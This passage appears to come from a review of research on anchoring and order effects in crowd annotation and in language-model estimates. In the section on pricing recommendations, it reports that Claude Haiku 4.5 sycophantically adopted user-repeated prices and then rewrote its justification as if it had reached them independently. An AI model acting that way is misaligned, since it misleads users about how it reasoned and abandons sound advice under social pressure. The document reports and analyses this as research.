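Now suppose each worker gets their own random order, and the true scores in the batch have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 30. X follows a good translation for some workers and a bad one for others, so the effect of the previous item averages about zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single worker's error grows from 10 to √(10² + 3²) = 10.4, but the average of 100 workers is now within about a point of 60 for both translations.

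A little bias remains. If the batch were unusually good, with a mean of 70, every translation in it would gain about 2 points, whatever the order. That would matter to someone comparing translations from different batches.

Mathur and colleagues found the same problem in translation scores. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one when each score came from one worker, and 0.12 higher when each was an average of 15 scores. This comparison doesn't adjust for translation quality, so part of the gap may come from good translations that happened to be next to each other.

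How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Each translation system in the dataset had many outputs placed at random in the batches, so its average score should be roughly right. The scores of individual translations are still biased, which is a problem for anyone who trains an automatic scoring program on them. Mathur and colleagues also point out that someone could cheat by always placing a system's output after a good translation.

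Workers appear to agree less when each sees the items in a separate random order. In the example, a shared order raises everyone's score for X by 4 points, which looks like consensus. High agreement between workers who saw the same order is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The Estonian project gave each annotator a different order, and its paper suggests that this may explain some of their disagreements.

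### Search results and the direction of the effect

Search companies pay people to judge how relevant documents are to a query, and earlier documents have shifted these judgments in both directions. In 2013, Falk Scholer and colleagues had 82 people judge documents on three topics, using a four-point scale. Each topic had 48 documents, and the experiment varied the relevance of the first 20, according to *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* by Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023). People who began with highly relevant documents scored the next 28 about 0.3 points lower than people who began with poor ones.

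Scholer and colleagues called this threshold priming, because the early documents seem to set the threshold for what counts as relevant. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) reports an effect in the same direction in language models.

In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015) tested whether judging one document affects an assessor's judgment of the next. They took 400 queries from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and randomly picked three documents for each, two as anchors and one as the target. The 220 assessors labelled documents Bad, Good or Perfect. One group of 81 judged only the targets, and two other groups each judged a different anchor before the target.

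After an anchor labeled Good or Perfect, the target was most likely to get the same label. This is assimilation, the opposite of what Scholer and colleagues found. After a Bad anchor, however, assessors were less likely to call the target Bad than assessors who saw no anchor.

The evidence is strong only for Good anchors. The paper gives p-values (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) of 0.003 for Bad anchors and 0.009 for Perfect ones. These values fit a test with one degree of freedom, but a comparison of two groups across three labels has two, so the correct values are about 0.012 and 0.034. The experiment also grouped anchors by the labels assessors gave them, so some of the matching Perfect labels may come from generous assessors. Strictness can't explain the reversal after Bad anchors, because a strict assessor should label both documents Bad.

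Shokouhi and colleagues think their findings are compatible with Scholer's. Twenty good documents may raise a person's general standard, whereas one good document may only lead them to expect that the next will be similar. If so, both effects could influence the same judgment. An assessor halfway through a very good batch might score everything a little low, but still score slightly higher right after a Perfect document. Testing this would require varying the early documents and the immediately preceding one separately.

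### Separating anchoring from other changes over a session

Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, looked for anchoring in Bing's everyday labelling work. The data included more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 judges, on a five-point scale from Bad to Perfect. The judges had passed a test, were paid by the hour and were audited regularly, so they had little reason to rush. Thomas and colleagues split the work into sessions separated by breaks of more than an hour, then compared the first label in each session with the later ones.

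If the first label was Perfect, later labels in the session were 47% more likely to be Perfect and 13% less likely to be Bad. If the first label was Bad, later labels were 9% more likely to be Bad. The same pattern held for Good and Excellent, but not for Fair, which judges used less often.

These figures alone are weak evidence of anchoring, because a generous judge will give more Perfect labels at every point in a session. Judges differed widely in generosity, with the middle half spanning about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

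Better evidence comes from how quickly the effect faded. Each successive label was less likely to match the first, until a match was no more likely than chance some time after the tenth label. A judge's general standards should not change that fast. But if sessions were long, such a brief effect can't explain much of the 47% figure, so some of that figure probably reflects differences between judges.

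Fatigue affects labeling differently. Scores rose by 1.09 points per hour on the 100-point scale, regardless of the first label. Consecutive scores also became more alike, and each label took about 0.16 seconds less than the one before. Thomas and colleagues suspect that tired judges assume a document is adequate instead of checking it.

Fatigue can be mistaken for anchoring, because a tired worker who keeps pressing the same button also produces a series of matching labels. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators gave longer and longer runs of the same label as they worked through their batches, and their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. But they spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on, so speed alone was not a sign of carelessness.

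Time of day had a larger effect than an hour of work. Bing's judges scored documents up to 3.8 points below average late at night, and up to 2.7 points above average at the best time of day. A judge who starts at 3 a.m. will tend to give a low first label and low later ones, even if the first has no influence on the rest. Differences between versions of a search engine are usually a few points at most, so a company could pick the wrong version because judges scored one at night and the other at lunchtime. Thomas and colleagues advise releasing the judging work for all versions at the same time.

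Familiarity can also raise scores. Each time a judge saw another page from the same website, the judge scored it about half a point higher. This effect depends on earlier items but not on the labels they received, so it isn't anchoring.

Left-side bias comes from the layout of a single screen. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained workers two pages of search results that were identical except for a neon green background that made one hard to read. The green page won 32% of the votes when on the left and 21% when on the right. Among experienced judges comparing ordinary pages, being on the left gave a page an advantage of only about 2%. Showing each page on the left half the time cancels this bias but has no effect on anchoring from earlier items.

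### Calibrating workers before they start

If workers need a few items to learn the scale, an employer can give them practice items first and discard those labels. Toker, Sarne and Schler tested this in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (2024), using customer reviews that workers rated from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). They ran 17 conditions with 1,640 workers from Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They took each review's true score to be its average rating from a large group of people who each saw the reviews in a different random order.

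They first confirmed that the opening reviews affected workers' later scores, which were lower after very positive reviews and higher after very negative ones. This is a contrast effect, as in Scholer's experiment, but it took only two or three reviews instead of 20. Without calibration, errors on the first five reviews were 19% larger than on the last five.

To find good practice reviews, Toker and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from the first three reviews whether a worker's later errors would be large or small. It was right 61% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. From it they drew rules for choosing the three:

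- The first should not be extreme in either direction.
- The second should be very negative.
- The third should be close to neutral.
- People should largely agree about the second and third.

Workers then rated three practice reviews chosen by these rules, followed by 15 real ones. On food reviews, their average error was 0.47 points. It was 0.54 after three random practice reviews and 0.58 with no practice, so even random practice helped a little. The rules also reduced the error on a second set of food reviews, from 0.44 to 0.34, and on hotel reviews, from 0.21 to 0.16.

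Toker and colleagues describe these as improvements of 19% to 24% over no practice, but their figures exclude the unavoidable error from workers having to give whole numbers when the true scores were averages such as 3.4. Adding this error back (about 0.2 points for the first food set and 0.25 for the others) reduces the improvements to between 11% and 15%.

Calibrating workers with practice reviews prevents some of the bias but can't repair scores they have already given. It also adds 20% more work to a short batch, with three practice reviews for every 15 real ones. In a batch of 200, three practice reviews would add very little work, but they might also make little difference, because uncalibrated workers had nearly caught up after 15 reviews. Calibration makes most sense when each worker does a short batch and only one or two people label each item. With many workers per item, showing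 each worker the items in a separate random order deals with most of the problem and needs no extra reviews.

### When the earlier item is another question

Workers often answer several questions about the same item, so an earlier answer may affect a later one even if the items are in random order. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 Prolific workers whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. They randomly assigned each worker to one of five layouts, and in each layout three workers labeled each of the same 3,000 tweets.

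| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. In the last two layouts, workers answered one question for up to 50 tweets and then answered the other for the same tweets. Each label was less common when its question came second, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 points for hate speech.

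Assimilation could explain only one of these drops. Workers who had mostly answered "no" about hate speech might have kept answering "no" about offensive language. But workers who had mostly answered "yes" about offensive language should then have found more hate speech, and they found less. Kern and colleagues suggest that workers may have grown tired by the time they reached the second round, which would fit both results.

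The layout also affected models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained versions of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout and tested them on other tweets. The models trained on single-screen labels detected offensive language with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for models trained on labels from the other layouts. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) has since varied the layout for seven language models labelling the same 3,000 tweets.

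Models trained on labels from the single-screen layout did worst even when the test labels came from the same layout. If workers using that layout had only applied a stricter definition of "offensive", these models should have had an advantage on that test. The layout may therefore have made the labels less consistent as well as less frequent. Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks.

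## How displayed ratings, suggested labels and pay anchor crowd workers

Giving each worker the items in a separate random order mostly averages out the effect of earlier items, but not the effect of anchors that the task's designer puts on the screen. Every worker who judges an item sees the same anchor, such as a note that eight out of ten people called a document relevant or a label suggested by a language model.

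### One task with four biased designs

Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, tested several designs of the same task on Mechanical Turk. Workers earned 3 cents per label for judging whether a document was relevant to a topic. The documents were web pages, news reports and medical articles that experts at NIST, the US standards institute, had already judged. When the task page showed only the topic, title and text, workers agreed with the experts about 80% of the time.

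In the anchoring design, workers first had to vote on a document's relevance after seeing only the topic and three nearly useless facts about the document: its age, its length and an unexplained random number called the "k-Index". They then saw the title and text and could change their vote. The first votes were 49% accurate, no better than guessing, and the final votes were 67% accurate. A control group that saw everything at once reached 81%.

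Workers who saw the text first and the useless facts second did as well as the control group. Eickhoff concludes that the uninformed first vote anchored the final one. However, some workers who saw the facts first may have kept their first vote to save effort. If 44% of them did so, with the first vote's accuracy of 49%, and the rest matched the control group's 81%, the final accuracy would be 0.44 × 49 + 0.56 × 81, or about 67%. Keeping the first vote would do no harm when the text came first, because workers had already read it when they voted.

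The other three designs tested related biases:

- **Ambiguity.** The page showed the same three facts next to the document. Workers called 59% of documents relevant when the facts were complete, but only 44% when the page gave them as "unknown".
- **Bandwagon.** The page showed how many of ten earlier workers had supposedly voted "relevant". The higher this invented number, the more often workers agreed, whether or not the document was relevant. When the page showed real votes instead, accuracy fell from 80% to 76%.
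- **Decoy.** Workers ranked three documents, only one of which was relevant. They put a particular irrelevant document first 12% of the time when the third document was unrelated to it, and 35% of the time when the third was a similar but worse one.

Eickhoff thinks the real votes reduced accuracy because workers copied early mistakes. But someone who copies a random earlier vote will be right as often as the person they copied, so copying alone should leave average accuracy near 80%. Perhaps workers also read less carefully once they could see an answer.

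A larger experiment used 4,500 pairs of topics and documents, with three workers per pair in each design.

| Design | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Plain | 79% |
| Decoy | 71% |
| Ambiguity | 70% |
| Bandwagon | 69% |
| Anchoring | 63% |

The decoy figure is not quite comparable with the others, because Eickhoff had to convert rankings into yes-or-no labels.

Eickhoff then used the labels to rank search systems that had entered past competitions. Depending on the competition, the correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.74 to 0.93 for the plain labels and 0.53 to 0.72 for the anchoring labels. The labels also affected search programs trained on them. On web pages, one program scored 0.28 for ranking quality (the maximum is 1) after training on plain labels and 0.22 after training on anchoring labels. The second score was lower than the 0.24 achieved by a standard formula that needs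 no training.

### Other people's ratings

Companies that collect ideas from the public often ask crowd workers to rate the ideas, and may show each worker the average rating so far. Görzen (2019), in *Can Experience be Trusted?*, tested this practice with 80 business ideas for selling perfume, which workers on Crowdflower rated from 1 to 7. One group saw no earlier rating, another saw the first group's average for each idea, and another saw a random number presented in the same way.

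The random numbers affected the ratings. The ideas' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.41 when workers saw no rating and 0.75 when they saw a random one. If the random numbers were spread evenly from 1 to 7, their standard deviation was about 1.7, and workers would have had to move their ratings roughly 40% of the way toward the numbers they saw to produce a spread of 0.75. The overall average also fell from 4.58 to 4.40, which is consistent with workers moving toward random numbers that averaged 4.

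Workers who knew more about perfume, retail or business models were no less likely to follow the random number they were shown. Ratings were about 0.08 points closer to that number for each extra year a worker had been on the platform. Workers who had been members for at least a year were slightly more confident in ratings that differed from those of two experts by 2 points or more. Giving experienced workers' ratings more weight would therefore not solve the problem of anchoring.

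Consumer ratings often use stars or bars instead of numbers. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023), in *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, tested whether purely visual anchors also influence ratings, with 246 people from a Berlin laboratory's participant pool. Participants rated quality by moving a slider and earned more the closer they came to the true quality. A marked interval showed where the true quality lay, with every point equally likely, so the best answer was always the middle.

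Some participants first saw a suggested rating at the top or bottom of the slider, which was always outside the interval. Others saw the average rating that their group of five had given in the previous round, although the quality in that round was unrelated to the quality in the current one. Compared with no suggestion, the top anchor raised ratings by 3.4% of the interval's width and the group's average raised them by 4.3%. The bottom anchor didn't lower them. The shifts were small, but participants could see the correct range throughout.

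Participants trusted the group's average more than the other anchors, and Oezcelik and Tolksdorf conclude that trust partly explains the average's effect. Their evidence is weak. People who reported more trust seemed to follow the average more closely, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Pay as a reference point

Pay can also act as an anchor if workers judge one task's pay by what they got for the last one. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, gave Mechanical Turk workers two tasks in a row, each with a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for good performance. In one experiment, workers had three minutes to click a moving button and earned the bonus for more than 400 clicks. In the other, they looked for five differences between two pictures. Each experiment had ten combinations of bonuses, with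 100 workers in each.

When both tasks carried the same bonus, its size made no detectable difference. Workers on 32 cents performed about as well as workers on 4 cents. Changing the bonus between the tasks did matter. Compared with workers who got 4 cents for both tasks:

- Workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 49 more clicks, or 0.3 more differences spotted.
- Workers whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents did worse by 36 clicks, or 0.6 differences.

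Yin and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts performance on the second task:

second result = C + α × first result + β × second bonus + γ × (second bonus − first bonus)

For clicks, γ was 1.66 clicks for each cent of bonus, so a 28-cent rise predicts about 46 extra clicks. β was 0.23 and not reliably different from zero. Workers therefore tried harder when the first bonus had been smaller, for a given second bonus.

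Yin and colleagues suggest that the first bonus anchors workers' idea of fair pay, and that they then work less if the second bonus falls short of it. In an earlier study by Mason and Watts, workers who received more also named a higher sum as appropriate, which supports the first half of this explanation. But Yin and colleagues didn't ask their own workers what they considered fair, and a pay cut might annoy people even if they had no fair price in mind. Yin and colleagues also excluded workers who couldn't correctly say afterward whether the bonus had changed. The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary group, which includes people who don't notice such changes.

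Neither experiment involved labeling, and the effect was less consistent in the picture task than in the clicking task. Both experiments also stopped after two tasks, so the results may not apply to an employer who raises bonuses gradually.

### Labels suggested by a language model

Many projects now have a language model label the items first and ask people to check the labels, which then act as informative anchors for the checkers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much this affects the result in a preregistered experiment with 410 Prolific workers and more than 7,000 annotations.

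The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Getting back to normal", and could give an excerpt several labels or none. A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw labels from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or answers already highlighted on the form. Five workers labeled each excerpt in each condition.

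Schroeder and colleagues then counted how many of GPT-4's labels the workers had also given, varying how many of the five workers had to agree on a label for it to count.

| Workers who had to agree | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The overlap at least doubled in every row. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference, and highlighting them produced the most unanimous agreement. Suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, raised the overlap to 65% when three workers had to agree.

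The suggestions also changed how often New Yorkers appeared to base their vaccine decisions on data. The control group found 4 excerpts in which someone did so, while workers who saw the plain list of suggestions found 19. A health department might plan a different campaign depending on which labels it used.

Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group. They took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 seconds without, although they spent some of that time answering an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

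### How suggestions inflate a model's measured accuracy

Researchers often measure a model's accuracy by comparing its labels with people's. A common measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that people also gave) and recall (the share of people's labels that the model also gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a model gives a label to 20 excerpts. Unaided workers give it to 10, including 7 of the model's 20. Measured against their labels, the model's precision is 7 ÷ 20, its recall is 7 ÷ 10, and its F1 is 0.47. Workers who see the model's suggestions give the label to 20 excerpts, including 16 of the model's. Precision, recall and F1 are now all 0.8, although the model's labels haven't changed.

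In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. For one label, about trust in community organizations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

The unaided labels aren't necessarily better. Workers in a preliminary test often disagreed with each other, and there were no expert labels to settle who was right. Some suggestions may have corrected mistakes. But the 0.79 still can't be used to measure GPT-4's accuracy, because GPT-4's suggestions influenced the labels it was scored against.

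Checking a model's labels is nevertheless common practice. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a project on detecting emotions in text, two annotators corrected a model's labels on 40 passages and agreed with them 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then tried hiding the model's labels, but went back to the original procedure for another 160 passages. The 70% to 80% agreement probably overstates how often the annotators would have chosen the same labels without seeing the model's first.

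### When the suggestion is wrong

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people catch a model's mistakes. They asked 2,784 Prolific workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. For each of ten tables, the page gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, including deliberate errors.

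Workers caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could recognize solely by applying the task's rules. There was no group without suggestions, so this doesn't show that the suggestions misled them. Workers might have found the rules just as hard on their own.

The experiment does show that effort affects which figures workers accept. Workers who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer rejections, whether the figures were wrong or right. Accepting a suggestion is sometimes just the quickest way to finish. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group find the errors and another correct them, but they didn't test this.

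A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect. Whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong didn't matter either, which suggests that workers didn't form a lasting opinion of the AI from them. Workers' existing opinions of AI mattered more. Those with a favorable view missed more errors than skeptical workers did, but skeptical workers rejected more correct figures.

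### Anchoring or sensible deference

Rastogi and colleagues told Mechanical Turk workers that a model was 85% accurate at predicting whether students would pass a class. The practice examples matched that figure, but in the main task the model was right only about 60% of the time. When the model was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who didn't, and Rastogi and colleagues called this anchoring bias. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025), Collins objects that following a suggestion isn't necessarily a bias, and that these workers were making reasonable use of what the researchers had told them.

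A simple calculation supports Collins. Suppose a worker is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the model is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the model is right on 0.85 × 0.20 = 17% of questions, and only the worker is right on 0.15 × 0.80 = 12%. The model is therefore right in 59% of their disagreements, so a worker who always accepts the model's answer will be right more often than one who never does.

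Collins also points out that workers who saw the predictions did better than unaided workers when the model was right. The measures that made them less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

The same objection applies to much of the evidence above. Görzen tried to answer it by analyzing only random ratings that were at least 2 points away from the experts' ratings. But workers couldn't tell that these ratings were random, so they had as much reason to trust them as they would have had to trust real ones. Workers in Schroeder's experiment may have taken "Suggested tags" to mean the answers their employer wanted, which would have given them a good reason to follow the tags, since the employer decides who gets paid.

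Suggestions can also remind people of labels they overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators usually chose correct labels but, in most categories, missed many others that applied. The model found some of these, such as "vegetarian" for someone who complains that a dish doesn't look vegetarian. The comparison covered only texts chosen for disagreement, so it is uncertain how often annotators miss labels in general. Still, some of the workers who followed GPT-4's suggestions may have seen a label, reread the text and correctly decided that it applied.

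Researchers can separate anchoring from deference by giving people advice that those people know is worthless. Psychologists who study advice often ask people for an estimate, show them someone else's, and then ask for a final one, as Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt did in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (2015). The weight people give the advice (w in the hint explanation) is how far they move from their first estimate, as a share of the distance to the advice. That weight should be zero if they know the advice is useless.

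In four experiments that Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt report in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, participants moved toward advice that the researchers had described as useless. The shift remained after the researchers allowed for any deliberate use of the advice. This anchoring effect was about as strong for good advice as for bad. If that holds, researchers can estimate deference by subtracting the weight people give to useless advice from the weight they give to good advice.

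An experiment on suggested labels could do the same with three groups:

- Workers who see no suggestions.
- Workers who see the model's real suggestions and an honest figure for its accuracy.
- Workers who see suggestions that belong to other, randomly chosen items, and who know this.

If workers' answers shifted toward suggestions they knew belonged to other items, that would be evidence of anchoring. Any additional shift toward the real suggestions would reflect deference or useful reminders. Workers should have to answer yes or no for every label, so that they can't miss one by accident or save effort by accepting a suggestion. Comparing the answers with expert labels would show whether following the suggestions made them better or worse.

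Neither Schroeder and colleagues nor Beck and colleagues included a group of workers who knew their suggestions were useless. The closest evidence comes from the slider experiment, in which the top anchor was visibly wrong and moved ratings by only about 3% of the interval. The tasks are very different, but this suggests that anchoring alone explains only part of the large shift toward GPT-4's labels. The cause of the shift hardly matters for measuring GPT-4's accuracy, because workers who defer to its labels for good reason also make it look more accurate.

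### Remedies

*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) adapts a list of questions about business decisions for people who design crowd tasks. It covers 12 problems: self-interest, liking for an item, groupthink, salience, confirmation bias, stereotypes, anchoring, the halo effect, sunk costs, overconfidence, neglect of bad outcomes, and fear of not getting paid. To check for groupthink, for example, designers ask whether workers can see other people's evaluations. If they find a problem, they can measure it, change the task, or describe it in the documentation for the data.

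The checklist is quick to use and could well have caught the problem with Eickhoff's bandwagon page. However, Draws and colleagues support it with only a case study and a review of published crowdsourcing papers. The review found that such biases could affect most studies but that researchers rarely reported them. Neither the case study nor the review shows that using the checklist produces better labels. The checklist's example of anchoring also actually describes contrast, since workers may be more likely to accept an ordinary saucepan as a paella pan after seeing several products unrelated to cooking than after seeing several real paella pans.

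Hiding other people's ratings has more direct support. In Eickhoff's experiments, workers were more accurate when they couldn't see earlier votes, and hiding the votes costs nothing. It also keeps the judgments independent. (Researchers face a similar choice when they decide whether to show earlier scores to a model judge.)

If workers need to see a suggestion eventually, they can judge the item themselves first. The *WhoSaidIt* annotators worked this way, and the researchers could then use the model's labels to look for omissions. But workers may stick to their first answer even when the suggestion is better, as many of Eickhoff's workers stuck to their uninformed first votes.

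Peer reviewers in one experiment were apparently not anchored by their first scores. Some reviewers scored a version of a paper that was meant to seem weaker, then revised their scores after seeing a better version. A control group saw only the better version. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) reports that a random control score had a 50.5% chance of beating a random revised score for overall scores and a 48.6% chance for the evaluation category, where 50% means no difference. Crowd workers who earn a few cents per label may be less willing to reconsider.

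Having workers judge first also loses much of the time that suggestions are meant to save. A faster compromise is to have workers label a random sample of items without suggestions and measure the model's accuracy only on that sample. Workers can then check the model's labels on the rest.

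## Whether irrelevant numbers move language models' estimates

Language models often shift their estimates toward a number in the prompt. In most experiments, though, the number was a hint, an offer or a suggestion that a sensible person might also have used. Random numbers have had less effect, especially on the newest models.

Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt ran one of the first tests of anchoring in language models in 2022. They added misleading code to the prompts of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, and its output moved toward that code. According to Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, the test mainly measured how much the model's accuracy fell. That shows the added code did harm, but it doesn't measure how far an estimate moves toward a number, so later researchers went back to numerical questions.

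### Comparison questions and stray numbers

Huang and colleagues created a set of 100 questions called SynAnchors. Sixty follow the standard procedure, in which the model answers a comparison question (such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords) and then gives an estimate in the same conversation. The other 40 begin with an unrelated statement. For example, the model reads that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then estimates the weight of a pelican in kilograms. A language model drafted the questions, and human annotators selected and checked them.

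Most models answered each question 100 times in each condition. A comparison question counted as anchored if the answers after the high and low anchors differed significantly and the anchoring index was above 0.4. (Huang and colleagues put the usual index for people at 0.4 to 0.6.) For the stray numbers, they compared answers with and without the unrelated statement:

relative error = average of |answer with the number − answer without it| ÷ answer without it

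These questions counted as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the relative error was above 0.2.

By these standards, each of the 11 models showed anchoring on between 22% and 61% of the questions. The table shows six of these models. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values learned during training.

| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Anchored comparison questions | Anchored stray-number questions |
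|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |

Stray numbers rarely affected the stronger models, but about a third of the comparison questions did. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which reason before they answer, had the lowest overall anchoring rates. They are also far larger than the small models in the table, so their lower rates could be due to reasoning, size, or both.

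Neither measure accounts for direction. Huang and colleagues use the absolute value of the index, so a shift away from the anchor counts as much as a shift toward it. Random variation also raises the relative error. If a model's answer is 6 kg half the time and 12 kg the other half, whether or not the prompt mentions the slot machine, its relative error will be about 0.38, well above the limit of 0.2. The question would then count as anchored if any small shift, even one away from 114, reached statistical significance. Small models may score badly on irrelevant numbers partly because their answers are erratic.

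### Facts and forecasts as hints

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun put the 62 questions from Yasseri and Reher's forecasting game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 30 times for each set of hints. As in the game, every prompt included a first hint, such as the temperature in Ottawa the previous Sunday, and all but the control prompt added a second hint that was either high or low. GPT-4 sometimes refused to make a prediction, so Lou and Sun asked for an educated guess instead.

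GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for the people who had played the game. Like those players, GPT-4 followed invented forecasts more closely than facts. Dividing the gap between its average answers by the gap between the hints gives about 0.25 for facts, such as a share's highest and lowest price the week before. The same calculation gives 0.88 for the invented forecasts from "Tom" and "Sally", which means GPT-4 came close to repeating whatever forecast it saw.

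Lou and Sun conclude that anchoring is more consistent in stronger models. They counted only 11 of 162 comparisons in which answers moved in the opposite direction from the hints, nine of them from GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5's answers varied more from run to run, so chance could more easily reverse the direction. GPT-4 was more predictable but not clearly easier to anchor, because when GPT-3.5 did follow the hints, its answers often moved further. On one question with hints 28 units apart, GPT-3.5's average answers differed by about 23 units and GPT-4's by 7.

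The control answers may also have been anchored, because the control prompt contained a hint. In 78 of 108 control tests, GPT-4 or GPT-4o gave practically the same number all 30 times. For the Ottawa question, GPT-4's number was 68°F, the same as the previous Sunday's temperature. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a second number, and can't show what the models would have estimated without either number.

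### Prices that someone suggests

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had language models negotiate prices with each other. They instructed the seller to use anchoring, then judged the negotiations with an objective and a subjective measure. The anchors influenced the models, though less so in reasoning models. But a seller's offer gives the buyer some idea of what the seller might accept, so a buyer who takes it into account isn't necessarily making a mistake.

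The same problem arises in pricing advice. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to act as pricing experts. They gave the models a description of a product and its costs, along with a price suggested by, for example, an intern, a manager or a reputable consulting firm, and collected more than 350,000 recommendations.

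When Claude and GPT-5.4 Mini saw a suggested price before answering, both moved toward it, but they gave it less weight as it became harder to justify. Claude generally gave more weight to suggestions from more credible sources. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the source mattered mainly when the suggested price matched the one it would have recommended anyway.

Claude was easier to sway after it had answered. A single follow-up message repeating the suggested price and its source often made it replace its own recommendation with that price. It also rewrote its justification as though it had worked out the new price independently. GPT-5.4 Mini changed its recommendations more cautiously.

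Claude resisted unreasonably low prices better than unreasonably high ones. The product cost $12 to make, so selling it for $10 would have lost money on every sale. In conversations where Claude had not already given in, it held out after repeated follow-ups 87% of the time against $10, but only 19% of the time against $160. Cohen and Hage-Youssef consider the two prices equally indefensible. Claude almost always gave in to less extreme prices, whether low or high.

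Anchoring can explain only part of this. A follow-up message also suggests that the user is unhappy with the answer, and models trained on people's ratings tend to defer to users who disagree (sycophancy). Every suggestion came from a named source, so the experiment can't show the effect of an irrelevant price.

Average scores can also misrepresent these results. When the suggested price was far from Claude's own but still plausible, repeated follow-ups split its answers into two groups. One group matched the suggestion exactly and the other stayed near Claude's original price, with very few answers in between. If Claude's own price was $50 and it adopted a suggestion of $80 in half of its conversations, the average would be $65, a price it almost never recommended. The median could jump from $50 to $80 if slightly more than half of the conversations ended in agreement.

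A much smaller pricing test, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, ran each of five models 20 times with a low anchor and 20 times with a high one. The index was 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar each gave the same answer in all 40 runs. Twenty identical answers to the same question are little more informative than one, so these three models might still follow an anchor in a different scenario.

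### The same number from a random or a reliable source

Researchers can separate anchoring from sensible use of evidence by describing the same number as random in one prompt and as reliable in another. An-Sheng Jhang does this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, which covers some of the newest models. Jhang's closest precedent is AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues that separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

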